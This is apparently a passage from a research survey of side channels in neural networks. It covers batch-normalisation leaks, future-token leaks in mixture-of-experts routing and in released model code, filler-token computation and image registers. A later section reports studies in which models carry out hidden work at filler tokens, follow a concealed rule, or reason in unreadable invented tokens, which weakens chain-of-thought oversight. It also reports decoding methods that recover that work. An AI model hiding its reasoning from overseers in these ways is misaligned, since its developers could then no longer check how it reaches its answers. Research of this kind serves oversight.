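In an appendix, He and colleagues compare training with and without the shuffle over the first 80 passes through the data. Without it, the network's accuracy at picking the right key quickly rose above 99.9%, but its features soon became less useful for a real task, classifying each picture by the labels of the pictures with the most similar features. They saw the same pattern in a version of the method that takes its wrong keys from the current batch. A version that compares each query with keys stored the last time the program processed each picture did not have the problem, as the explanation predicts, because the stored keys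 were computed in batches with different pictures.

The shuffle is good evidence because it changes only how the pictures are grouped. The network still has batch normalisation, with all its effects on the speed and stability of training. The curves don't show what the trace looks like, but it is hard to see why regrouping would matter if the network weren't using information from the other pictures in the group.

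Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, state that the leak occurs and fix it another way. Their method, SimCLR, compares views within a single batch. The default batch has 4,096 pictures with two views of each, so every view has one match and 8,190 wrong candidates. They computed the mean and standard deviation across all the processors together. Every view is then normalized with the same statistics, so the statistics can't help the network tell views apart.

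SimCLR could also match crops by colour. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, and Chen and colleagues found that counts of pixel intensities were enough to tell pictures apart. Pooling the statistics does not remove this shortcut, because the colours are in the photographs themselves, so the researchers altered the colours at random. Making these changes eight times stronger raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on the features from 59.6% to 63.2%, but lowered that of a network trained on human labels from 77.0% to 75.7%.

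### Where BYOL's ability came from

In 2020, some researchers suspected that a leak of this kind was the secret of a successful method called BYOL (Bootstrap Your Own Latent). BYOL has no wrong candidates. One network, the online network, processes one view of a picture and predicts what a second network, the target network, will output for another view. The target network's weights are a slowly updated average of the online network's. The loss measures only how well the prediction matches:

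loss = −(similarity between the prediction and the target's output)

BYOL's two networks could get a perfect score by giving the same output for every picture. Researchers call this collapse, and it makes the features useless. In SimCLR and MoCo, the wrong candidates prevent collapse because the loss rewards the network for giving different pictures different outputs. BYOL's loss has no such reward, yet BYOL learned good features.

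Fetterman and Albrecht, and separately Tian and colleagues, suggested that batch normalisation could be pushing the pictures apart, as the missing wrong candidates would have done. It rescales any differences within a batch to a standard size. If three pictures have the nearly identical values 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2, the outputs are about −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

In *BYOL works even without batch statistics* (2020), Richemond, Grill and colleagues, several of whom helped create BYOL, first confirmed that removing every batch normalisation layer cut accuracy on a 1,000-class test from 74.3% to 0.1%, the same as guessing. This drop is consistent with the leak but doesn't isolate it, because batch normalisation also keeps the values inside a network at a reasonable scale, and removing the layers removes that effect too.

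They then separated the two. Before training, they passed one batch through the network and recorded the mean and standard deviation at each normalisation layer. They removed the layers, put a simple scaling and shift in their place, and set these from the recorded values:

starting scale = 1 / *σ* and starting shift = −*μ* / *σ*

(Both started at zero in the last such layer of each block.) Training could adjust these numbers afterwards, but the program never again computed anything across a batch. This network reached 65.7% without collapsing, so BYOL does not need batch statistics to prevent collapse.

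It was still well short of 74.3%, and the leak might have explained the difference. So Richemond and colleagues trained another version with group normalisation, which computes its means and standard deviations within a single picture, and weight standardisation, which rescales the network's weights. Neither lets one picture affect another. This version reached 73.9%, 0.4 points below the original.

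These results refute the claim that BYOL depends on comparing pictures through the batch. Batch normalisation still matters to the original design, probably because it makes up for badly scaled starting weights. The original network may also benefit from batch statistics, since the experiments show only that BYOL can work without them. The 73.9% version also used different settings for the learning rate and for how quickly the target network changes, so the remaining 0.4-point difference is hard to attribute to any particular cause. The experiments don't explain why BYOL avoids collapse.

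They also don't cast doubt on the leak in MoCo, where the evidence comes from shuffling. According to Wu and Johnson, BYOL already pooled its statistics across processors, so it never had that particular leak.

In both cases, the first experiment could easily have misled people. StyleGAN2 had other side channels, so removing its noise made a real one look harmless. In BYOL, a supposed side channel looked essential when batch normalisation was removed, because the layer also served another purpose.

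### When experts choose the words

Language models can leak information from later words in a similar way. A mixture-of-experts model has layers that contain many small networks, called experts. A router scores how well each expert suits each token, and only a few experts process that token. This lets designers build very large models that take little compute to run, because most of the weights are unused for each token.

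In the usual arrangement, token choice, each token goes to the experts with the highest scores for it. Some experts then get far too many tokens and others hardly any, so designers often add a penalty to the loss to balance the load. In expert choice, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2022, each expert instead gets a fixed number of tokens, the ones that score highest for that expert. Every expert therefore gets the same amount of work, and no penalty is needed.

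Tokens now compete with later tokens to be processed. Suppose an expert takes two tokens from a text of four, and their scores are 0.6, 0.5, *x* and 0.1. If the third token's score *x* is 0.2, the expert processes the first and second tokens. If *x* is 0.9, it processes the first and third and skips the second. At the second token, the model is supposed to predict the third, and whether the expert processed the second token gives it information about the answer. The causal mask on the attention layers does not prevent this, because the information comes through the router.

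In training, the whole text is available, so a model can learn to use information from later words. When it writes new text, those words don't exist yet. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) describes this mismatch between training and use as the central difficulty with expert choice. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) notes the same leak in models that run their layers repeatedly and select which tokens go through another round.

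### How many bits could leak

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, calculated how much information the selections could carry. Suppose a layer has *N* experts, the text has *T* tokens, and an average of *K* experts process each token. Let *R* = *K*/*N*, the fraction of the tokens that each expert takes. Each expert then takes *m* = *RT* tokens, and the number of ways to choose them is:

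(*T* / *m*) × ((*T* − 1) / (*m* − 1)) × … × ((*T* − *m* + 1) / 1)

There are *m* factors, and each is at least *T*/*m*, so each is greater than (*T* − *m*)/*m*, which equals (1 − *R*)/*R*. The number of ways is therefore greater than ((1 − *R*)/*R*)<sup>*m*</sup>. Taking the logarithm gives the bits for one expert, and multiplying by *N* and dividing by *T* gives the bits per token for the whole layer:

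capacity > *N* × *RT* × log<sub>2</sub>((1 − *R*)/*R*) / *T* = *K* × log<sub>2</sub>((1 − *R*)/*R*)

For 16 experts with an average of two per token, *R* is 1/8 and (1 − *R*)/*R* is 7. That gives 2 × log<sub>2</sub>(7), or about 5.6 bits per token in each layer, and about 50 bits over nine layers. Wang and colleagues' models had a vocabulary of 32,064 tokens, and identifying one takes about 15 bits. By this calculation, the selections can carry more than enough information to identify the next token at every position.

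The calculation assumes that every possible selection could be used to encode information about later words. In practice, a token's own score largely determines which experts process it, and that score depends on words already available to the model, so the actual leak could be far smaller.

### How much did leak

Wang and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and varied the size of the chunks in which tokens competed for each expert. They tested chunks of 8,192 tokens (four training texts), 2,048 tokens (one text) and 512 tokens.

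The training loss was abnormally low, by about 10%, with chunks of 512 tokens, but not with chunks of 2,048 or 8,192. Smaller chunks might have improved training for some legitimate reason, so the team also shuffled the tokens across the batch before dividing them into chunks. The chunks stayed the same size, but each token now competed mostly with tokens from unrelated places. The abnormal drop disappeared, so it had depended on which tokens shared a chunk.

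The drop was also small compared with the theoretical capacity of 50 bits per token. Wang and colleagues trained a smaller model with a different routing method, and its perplexity of 9.50 corresponds to a loss of about 3.2 bits per token. If the expert-choice model's loss was similar, a 10% drop is about 0.3 bits per token.

The formula also can't explain why chunk size mattered, because *T* cancels out of it. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a tighter limit that does depend on the chunk. Each expert processes the tokens whose scores reach a cutoff. Once the cutoff is fixed, whether an expert processes a token depends only on that token's own score. Later words can therefore affect the selection only by changing the cutoff, which a computer typically stores in 16 or 32 bits.

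For the same 16 experts and 16-bit cutoffs, that makes 256 bits per layer for the whole chunk. The limit per token over nine layers is then:

| Chunk size | Limit per token, nine layers |
|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 4.5 bits |
| 2,048 tokens | 1.1 bits |
| 8,192 tokens | 0.3 bits |

With 32-bit cutoffs, the limits double, but a chunk of 512 tokens still allows 9 bits per token, too few to identify the next token every time. This fits the experiment much better, since the leak appeared only in the smallest chunks.

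Sun and colleagues also prove that the larger figure would be correct if the cutoff had unlimited precision. They imagine a text in which each token's score falls exactly in the middle of the range where the cutoff could still lie. Each selection then halves that range and reveals one new bit of the cutoff. With enough digits, a cutoff could encode any selection, but real scores have only enough digits for a few such steps.

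Sun and colleagues found no abnormal drop in training loss in their runs, but their smallest chunk was about 2,000 tokens, and Wang and colleagues had not found a drop at that size either. Training loss was higher with the smallest chunks, at 2.874, than with chunks of 8,000 tokens (2.844) or 64,000 tokens (2.836). When they tested the models with a routing rule that uses no later words, the loss of the model trained on the smallest chunks rose to 2.910, while that of a model trained on chunks of 512,000 tokens rose only from 2.840 to 2.843. Sun and colleagues attribute the larger gap to the cutoff, which varies more from chunk to chunk when chunks are small. The gap would also widen if the model had been using a slight leak from later words and then lost it, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

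### Routing without later words

One way to keep the work even without a leak is to adjust the router using only text it has already processed. The method that Wang and colleagues proposed keeps token choice but adds a bias to each expert's scores when selecting experts. After each batch, the program lowers the bias of every expert that had too many tokens and raises the others:

new bias = old bias + 0.001 × (+1 if the expert had too few tokens, −1 if it had too many)

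The balancing method avoids using the current text's counts of tokens per expert, because that would let later words affect earlier ones. In a model with 1 billion weights, the busiest expert received about 4% more tokens than its fair share on average, compared with 72% more in a model trained with the usual penalty. Perplexity was also slightly better, at 9.50 against 9.56.

Token choice gives every token the same number of experts, whereas expert choice can spend more computation on some tokens than others. Recent designs try to keep that advantage. Sun and colleagues give each expert a cutoff based on a moving average over past batches, and an expert processes any token that exceeds it:

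new cutoff = 0.999 × old cutoff + 0.001 × (the cutoff expert choice would have used on this batch)

In a model with 2.4 billion weights, this method gave a loss of 2.620, compared with 2.621 for expert choice with chunks of 256,000 tokens and 2.687 for token choice. The moving average is unreliable at first, so training uses ordinary expert choice for the first 4,000 steps. The competing pool in those steps is so large that the upper bound on the leak per token is tiny.

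*Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* also looks for variable computation within token choice. Sun and colleagues describe it as extending an approach in which some experts do nothing, so a token sent to one of them skips that computation. Where a token is sent depends on its own score and not on any later word.

Another approach routes whole segments of text together. *CAMEx* (2025) uses a method by Zhong and colleagues that averages the model's internal values over one segment and uses the average to blend the experts for the next. Averaging over the whole text would break the rule against using later words. The first segment has no predecessor, so it uses its own average, and the designers stop training from adjusting the router through that average. This removes the pressure to exploit the leak in the first segment but doesn't close it.

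Some designers instead let tokens from different texts compete with each other, so no token competes with later words from its own text. But the treatment of one text then depends on the others in the batch, which is the same problem that image networks had. Sun and colleagues point out that this raises privacy concerns when a company processes several customers' texts together.

### A future-word leak in released code

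Later words can also leak through a programming error. In *The Mask Is Not the Model*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) found the same faulty lines in the published code for two language models, Zamba2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-H. Both models combine attention with state-space layers, which process a text in chunks and pass a running summary from each chunk to the next. The code added up the contributions along the wrong dimension, so the summary passed to a chunk could include information from that chunk and later ones.

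To test whether information flows backwards, Kim and colleagues run a model on a text, change only the last token, and run it again. If none does, the internal values at all earlier positions should be exactly the same. In the 8-billion-weight version of Nemotron-H, whose chunks are 128 tokens long, the largest difference was zero for texts of 64, 127 and 128 tokens, but about 0.74 for a text of 192 tokens. When they replaced the faulty lines with the correct ones, the difference went back to zero.

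The researchers nearly missed the error. Their first survey tested eight public models on texts of 48 tokens, and every model passed. A text that short fits inside a single chunk, so the faulty step has nothing to pass on. Three other models also seemed to pass, until the researchers noticed that those models, as loaded on their computers, gave the same output for every input. They now accept a clean result only if the test also detects a leak they planted in the same model.

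Engineers usually check for this kind of leak by inspecting the attention mask. Kim and colleagues planted 192 leaks in the eight models, all outside the masks, which were still correct, so inspecting the masks found none of them. Their own test found every leak and identified the right layer each time. Comparing only the final outputs also detected every leak in the 96 trials where they tried it, but could not identify the layer.

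Shuffling worked less well here than it had with MoCo and expert choice. The researchers shuffled all the words after a certain point and checked whether the model's loss on the earlier words changed. This test missed 25 of the 96 planted leaks. Shuffling can detect a leak only if it moves the words or pictures that supply the information. Many leaks reach only one token ahead, and for the words being scored, that token came before the shuffled section.

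The faulty code runs when a computer lacks certain optional high-speed components, and Kim and colleagues could not test the high-speed version. The error also appears in a copy of Zamba2 with random weights, so it comes from the program rather than from training. The test shows that later words change the values at earlier positions, but it doesn't show that either model learned to use them.

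## Language models that compute on meaningless filler tokens

Some language models solve more problems when filler tokens, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 300, come between the question and the answer. The filler is the same for every question, so it contains no information about any particular answer, but it lets the model do more computation before it answers.

### Working space without information

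A transformer passes every token through all of its layers, including tokens that have nothing to do with the question. When a dot follows the question, the model can use attention to gather numbers from the question at the dot's position and combine them there. It can then use the result at the position where it produces its answer.

The dots add parallel computation without allowing more sequential steps. In a model with 60 layers, 100 dots add 6,000 layer computations. But passing a result from one position to another also means moving up a layer, so no chain of computation from the question to the answer can be longer than 60 layers.

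Written reasoning, or chain of thought, removes this limit. The model chooses each token using the output of its last layer, and that token then enters the first layer at the next position. A hundred written tokens therefore allow a chain of about 6,000 steps. A dot can't carry a result back to the first layer, because it is the same whatever the last layer computed.

### A task that suits filler

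In 2023, most language models gained nothing from filler. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) point out in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 scored the same with and without it on common tests of maths and question answering. GPT-4 was an exception, gaining about 10 percentage points on a set of school maths word problems but little or nothing on three other kinds of maths problem. Pfau and colleagues suspected that the usual tests were unsuitable, so they built a task that splits easily into parallel parts.

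In the 3SUM task, the model receives a list of short digit strings and has to determine whether any three of them add up to a multiple of ten in every place. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10.

Four strings make six pairs, and each dot can handle one pair. One dot adds 10 and 73 place by place to get 83. At the next layer, the same dot checks whether any remaining string completes the sum, and 27 does. Other dots check the other pairs at the same time, and the answer position only has to detect whether any dot found a match. Twelve strings make 66 pairs and 220 triples, which is a lot to check without extra positions.

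Pfau and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on this task. The models learned it with or without filler when the input had six strings of three digits. With twelve strings, the model with filler reached 100% accuracy, while the one without it stayed at 66%, close to guessing, despite five times as much training. To check that the filler dots contributed to the computation, the researchers retrained only the last attention layer of a trained model to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them.

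The models learned to use filler only when half of their training examples had the pair sums written out in place of the dots. When every example had dots, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than without filler. Examples of step-by-step reasoning, in which each step depends on the one before, didn't help either. Most human reasoning works this way, so Pfau and colleagues thought that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler. They also expected integer addition to be too simple for filler to help large models.

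Another approach is to train a model with a special "pause" token that delays its answer. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), Goyal and colleagues found that this helped on a range of tests when the pauses were included from the start of training, but gave mixed results when they were added only in a later stage.

### Recent models benefit without special training

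Newer models can use filler tokens without such training, and arithmetic was one of the tasks where they gained most. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) tested models on 907 mostly easy competition maths problems and on computer-generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations. He included ten solved examples in each prompt and told the model to answer with a number and no reasoning.

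Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the competition problems without filler. It solved 51% when a count from 1 to 300 followed each problem, 50% with repeated dots, and 51% with 300 words of lorem ipsum, a placeholder Latin text. Greenblatt compared results on the same problems with and without the count, and a difference this large would arise by chance about four times in ten million. Written reasoning helped much more, raising the score to 90.6% when Opus 4.5 could reason for up to 12,000 tokens.

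Not every model gained:

| Model | Competition problems, without → with filler | Arithmetic, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% → 51.0% | 46.8% → 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% → 46.1% | 43.2% → 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1% → 53.3% | 53.2% → 31.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% → 29.1% | 25.0% → 26.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2% → 30.4% | 16.7% → 18.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% → 20.8% | 15.8% → 14.3% |

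The strangest result is that Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score fell sharply when the filler was a count from 1 to 100. The numbers in the count may have interfered with those in the problem, but the same count helped Gemini 2.5 Pro. The extra positions themselves didn't cause the drop, because Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 53.2% to 68.3% when Greenblatt repeated the problem ten times instead of adding the count.

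Repeating the problem worked at least as well as filler for most models. A repeat adds no new information, but it provides more than extra space to compute. The causal mask prevents words in the first copy from drawing on later ones, while every word in the second copy can draw on the whole of the first.

### Four tasks with known intermediate values

Greenblatt's scores don't show what happens at the filler positions. Brauer and colleagues chose four tasks with known intermediate values so they could look for those values inside the models. They used DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large open-weight models, and put five solved examples containing filler in each prompt. The table shows accuracy without filler and with one of the filler amounts that worked better.

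| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Sum of two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

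DeepSeek V3 gained 30 points on the equations, although it had barely gained on Greenblatt's problems, so a model that benefits little on one task may benefit a lot on another. The net gain of 3 points on the two-fact questions understates the effect of filler. With a count as filler, 9% of those questions went from wrong to right, while others went from right to wrong.

Filler placed before the question gave no gain. The working-space explanation predicts this, because the causal mask stops those positions from using information from the question.

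A model can also write the filler itself. Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5, a newer model that normally reasons in writing, to produce filler without any written reasoning. It did so in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% when it wrote 25 dots and to 45.8% when it counted to 25.

### What the model computes at the dots

Brauer and colleagues inspected the model's internal values with the logit lens. This method takes the values at a given position and layer and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's output into a token, which gives a rough reading of what those values represent.

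In questions that required adding two numerical facts, the first number was clearest at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. For the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the sequence would be 74, then 6, then 80. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still readable at the dots but the sum was missing, so the failure was usually in the addition.

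In the example equation, the intermediate values are 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 works through such values in successive layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, the same values appeared in the same order through the layers, but spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. These results fit the argument that filler makes a computation wider without making it longer. They don't explain why extra width helps so much with a sequence of sums. The dots may let the model make several attempts at a step it often gets wrong, but nobody has tested this.

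A value that researchers can read at a dot might still play no part in the answer. As a language model processes a text, it stores values at every position for later positions to use. To test whether the values at the dots affect the answer, Brauer and colleagues ran the model on two questions that differed only in the fact, then replaced the values stored at the dots in one with those from the other. For example, the answer to "Mozart's age at death plus 93" is 128. If the dots' values come from the same question about Beethoven, who died at 56, then 149 should become more likely.

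Across 500 pairs with 100 dots each, the transplant typically raised the other question's answer from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible outputs, and in 13% of pairs it became the model's answer. Across 409 pairs of equation problems, the other problem's answer rose from 236th to 15th place and became the model's answer in 6% of pairs. The transplant changed the model's answer in 35% of the equation pairs, usually to something other than the other problem's answer.

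The effect also depended on position. In questions about two facts, replacing only the 12 positions where the first fact was most readable had 93% of the effect of replacing all 53. Replacing the other 41 had little effect.

The text of the question stays the same in a transplant, so these shifts must come from what the model had computed at the dots. The fairly low rate of complete swaps suggests that much of the information used at the answer position also comes directly from the question.

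### Does filler only change how the model treats the prompt?

A count from 1 to 300 might help even if the model does no useful computation at the filler positions. For example, it could make the prompt look more like a serious test and so change the style of the model's response.

When Greenblatt told Opus 4.5 that the filler would give it extra space to process the problem, as he usually did, it scored 51.1%. It scored 50.4% without this explanation and 51.1% when he called the numbers "distractor tokens". When he promised filler but supplied none, it scored 45.8%, almost the same as the 45.2% it scored with no filler and no mention of it. For this model, the improvement evidently comes from the filler itself, however it is described.

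These tests don't rule out that filler tokens change the model's style of response, and other experiments show that they do. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) compared 17 kinds of filler, including digits of pi, Fibonacci numbers and lists of animals. If filler only gave the model room for more computation, all 17 kinds should work about equally well at the same length.

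Nearly all the kinds of filler tested helped Claude Opus 4.5, and none made it worse. A count to 100 raised its accuracy at multiplying four-digit numbers from 71.8% to 81.8%.

Qwen3.5-397B behaved very differently. It scored 90.6% on the multiplications without filler. Using Fibonacci numbers as filler added 1.5 points, but lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced its accuracy to nearly zero. These lists changed the model's response format from short answers to long outputs.

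For Qwen3-235B, an older model, the kinds of filler that hurt performance most when the prompt had no solved examples gave the best results when it had five or ten.

Baherwani and colleagues also blocked the filler positions from using anything before them. On multiplication without solved examples, the gain remained. Those positions could not have computed anything about the question, so the benefit must have come from something else, such as a change in how attention spreads over the prompt. Filler placed before a question also has no access to the question, yet it gave no gain on the tasks that Brauer and colleagues used. Each explanation probably holds for some models and tasks.

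This makes some other reported gains hard to interpret. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, found that untrained filler raised the score of a small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, by up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions. Larger models gained less, whereas in Greenblatt's tests it was mostly the weaker models that gained little. Jang and colleagues suggest that small models most need the extra capacity, but their prompts contained no solved examples, and they did not test whether the gain depends on computation about the question. More than 64 padding tokens severely harmed the performance of most of their models, which suggests that a token's familiarity matters as well as the space it provides for computation.

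For DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, however, the transplants are direct evidence that the models do useful computation at the filler positions. A change in response style would not explain why the answer shifts towards one particular number.

### Background patches used as storage

Researchers had already found that image networks do something similar with the plainer parts of a picture, and the discovery led to a common change in the networks' design. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and treats each one as a token. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) reported that about 2% of the patches in DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer, had internal values roughly ten times larger than the rest. These were mostly patches of plain background that looked much like their neighbours.

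The researchers trained simple classifiers on single patches to find out what these large values represented. A classifier could recover a patch's position in the picture only 22.8% of the time from an unusual patch, compared with 41.7% from a normal one. But unusual patches were much more useful for identifying the subject of the whole picture. On a collection of aircraft photographs, a classifier identified the aircraft 79.1% of the time from one unusual patch and 17.1% from one normal patch. The model had apparently overwritten the details of some uninformative patches to store information about the whole picture.

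Using patches as working space overwrites details that matter to anyone who uses the model to label or locate things in the picture. Darcet and colleagues therefore added spare tokens, called registers, which don't correspond to any part of the picture and are discarded at the end. When they retrained the models with registers, the unusually large patch values disappeared. DINOv2's score at finding objects without labels rose from 35.3 to 55.4 on one standard image collection, but OpenCLIP's fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1.

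Registers are now standard in some designs, such as *ViT-5* (2026), which uses four. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes a way to get much the same effect in a model that has already been trained, by editing the activity of the few neurons that create the large values.

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that registers treat a symptom rather than its cause. They measured how often the patch most similar to the network's summary of the whole picture lay on the main object. It did so for 42.7% of pictures in an ordinary vision transformer, 41.5% in one with registers, and 68.4% in a convolutional network. They attribute the transformers' lower scores to training with one label per picture, which does not reward the network for keeping information about the object in the patches that show it. In a smaller model, limiting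 each patch's attention to its surroundings raised the score from 50.1% to 59.8% but lowered classification accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%. Sharing information across the whole picture evidently helps the network classify it, even though it obscures where objects are.

### Padding in text-to-image models

Text-to-image models usually pad every prompt to the same length so that they can process prompts in batches. Ordinary language models mask out the padding tokens, but many image generators don't. These generators can use the tokens to store information, unlike the padding around an image, which can reveal position.

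*Padding Tone* (2025) reports tests on six text-to-image generators, each with a text encoder that turns the prompt into numbers for the diffusion model. The researchers replaced either the words of a prompt or its padding with "clean" padding, which had been processed without any prompt, and looked at what remained in the picture.

In Stable Diffusion 2 and Stable Diffusion XL, the padding made almost no difference. Their text encoders were kept fixed while the rest of the model was trained, so they never learned to use the padding tokens. In two generators whose text encoders were also trained for making images, the padding contained enough information to produce recognisable pictures without the words. Images from one of these, LLaMA-UNet, matched the prompt better when made from the padding alone than from the words alone.

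FLUX also has a fixed text encoder, but its diffusion model updates the text tokens as it generates the picture. The padding started with almost no information and acquired some during this process. Pictures made with only the words replaced scored 0.72 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. Replacing the padding as well lowered the score to 0.46. For a prompt about a raccoon napping in a cosy living room, the padding preserved the cosy style but not the rest of the scene.

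Newer image generators often use a chat language model as their text encoder. These generators put each prompt in a fixed template, and a few of the template's tokens follow the user's words. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, studied five of these tokens in Qwen-Image. With short prompts, the image tokens attended to these five about four times as much as to all the words of the prompt combined.

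The template tokens carried little information about the prompt when they entered the diffusion model. Li and colleagues replaced them with an average over 100 other prompts, and the pictures hardly changed. Further experiments suggest that the first layer copies the prompt's meaning into the picture's tokens, the next layer copies the object's identity from there into the template tokens, and later layers read it from the template. As with filler after a question, the network uses these positions to store information while it works, and their initial content matters little.

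### Whether this is a shortcut

Filler is a side channel because it gives the model computation that nobody meant to provide. "Shortcut" is a less suitable word. A network that classifies stars and moons by their location has not learned their shapes, so it fails when the shapes move. But a model that computes 102, 81 and 243 at a row of dots solves the equations by the same steps a person would, so there is no reason to expect it to fail on new ones.

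The word fits better if the intended mechanism includes showing the work. Developers who read a chain of thought to check how a model reached its answer want the steps to appear in the text. If the model carries out those steps at the dots instead, the text doesn't show them, which weakens the check but doesn't make the answer less sound.

The image models are a mixed case. They store information in spare space, such as a blank patch of sky, much as language models use filler tokens. But Shi and colleagues call the background patches shortcuts, because the network can use them to meet its training objective without tracking where the object is.

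### Reading a chain of thought as a record

A language model can compute at every token of a written explanation, whatever the token means. Its chain of thought may therefore leave out steps that the model carried out while writing it, and those steps may concern something other than what the words describe.

Baherwani and colleagues tested whether a model could use filler for a hidden purpose. They told Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers, but to reply "N/A" whenever the product was odd. With filler, it replied "N/A" to 44.5% of the problems with odd products, up from 33.5% without filler, and it multiplied just as well when the product was even. The model needed only the numbers' last digits to apply this rule, since a product is odd exactly when both numbers are odd. Filler brought no significant gain on two harder rules, based on remainders after division by 3 and 7, so the results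 don't show that filler would help a model pursue a complicated secret plan.

Training didn't easily strengthen the ability either. Baherwani and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-235B with filler. The model came to prefer certain kinds of filler, but they didn't lastingly improve its test scores. In another experiment, the model wrote out its reasoning for two questions in turn, and the researchers rewarded it for keeping anything relevant to the second question out of its reasoning for the first. Replacing the first question's reasoning with a single random token didn't change the model's accuracy, so it had not hidden any work there that it needed for the second question.

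The limit on sequential steps gives some further reassurance, because a model can't use dots alone, however many, to solve a problem that takes more steps in a row than it has layers. It has to write something down, but what it writes need not be readable. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) trained models to reason in invented tokens with no meaning in any language. During part of the training, the invented tokens could draw on a written explanation but the answer could not, so anything useful in the explanation had to reach the answer through the invented tokens. The models did about as well as with ordinary written reasoning, using up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens.

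Unlike filler such as dots, these invented tokens can carry information and return a result to the first layer, because the model chooses each one. They allow long chains of steps that a person can't follow.

Someone with access to the model's internal values may still be able to read its hidden work. Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens to every filler position, subtracted the average over many questions, and gave the 50 strongest tokens for each question to a second language model. For questions the original model had answered correctly, the second model named the right intermediate values 82–94% of the time, depending on the task, without seeing the question.

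Part of this success came from clues in the surrounding words. For sums of two facts in DeepSeek V3, the rate fell from 82% to 36% when the researchers removed all non-numeric tokens from the list, including fragments of the elements' names. The tasks were also easy to decode because every intermediate value was a number or a name. The method would be less suited to finding something like an intention to deceive, which no single token expresses. Brauer and colleagues have not tried it on a model trained to hide its work.

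## Language models that improve when trained on random rewards

In 2025, researchers found that one language model became much better at maths problems when a coin toss decided which of its answers to reward. The tosses were unrelated to which answers were right and, unlike filler, gave the model no extra room to compute. The main candidate explanations for the improvement are a bias in the rule that updates the weights, test problems the model had memorised, and abilities the model already had but seldom used.

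### Scoring answers against their group

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes a solution to a maths problem, and the program gives it a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a popular way of turning these rewards into weight changes. For each question the model writes a group of answers, often 16, and the program compares each one with the rest of the group:

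advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in answers with a negative advantage.

Writing answers is slow, so the program usually makes several updates from each batch of them. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers, and GRPO limits how far it can move before writing new ones. Let *r* be a token's new probability divided by its old one. For each token, training tries to raise:

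the smaller of *r* × advantage and (*r* kept between 0.8 and 1.2) × advantage

With clipping, once a token in a rewarded answer has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further brings no gain, so training stops raising it. In a penalised answer, training stops lowering a token's probability once the token has become 20% less likely.

### Coin tosses in place of correct answers

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model with 7 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. They tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, where it began at 49.4%. In separate runs they replaced the usual reward with worse and worse substitutes:

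| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Rewarding 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of answers at random eventually raised accuracy by 15 to 20 percentage points. At the 0.1% rate, only about one answer in each batch of 1,024 earned a reward. The model didn't change when no answers were rewarded.

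Other models gained little or nothing from random rewards. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, performed about as well as before, and Meta's Llama models barely improved or got worse. Correct rewards did help OLMo, so the training itself was working.

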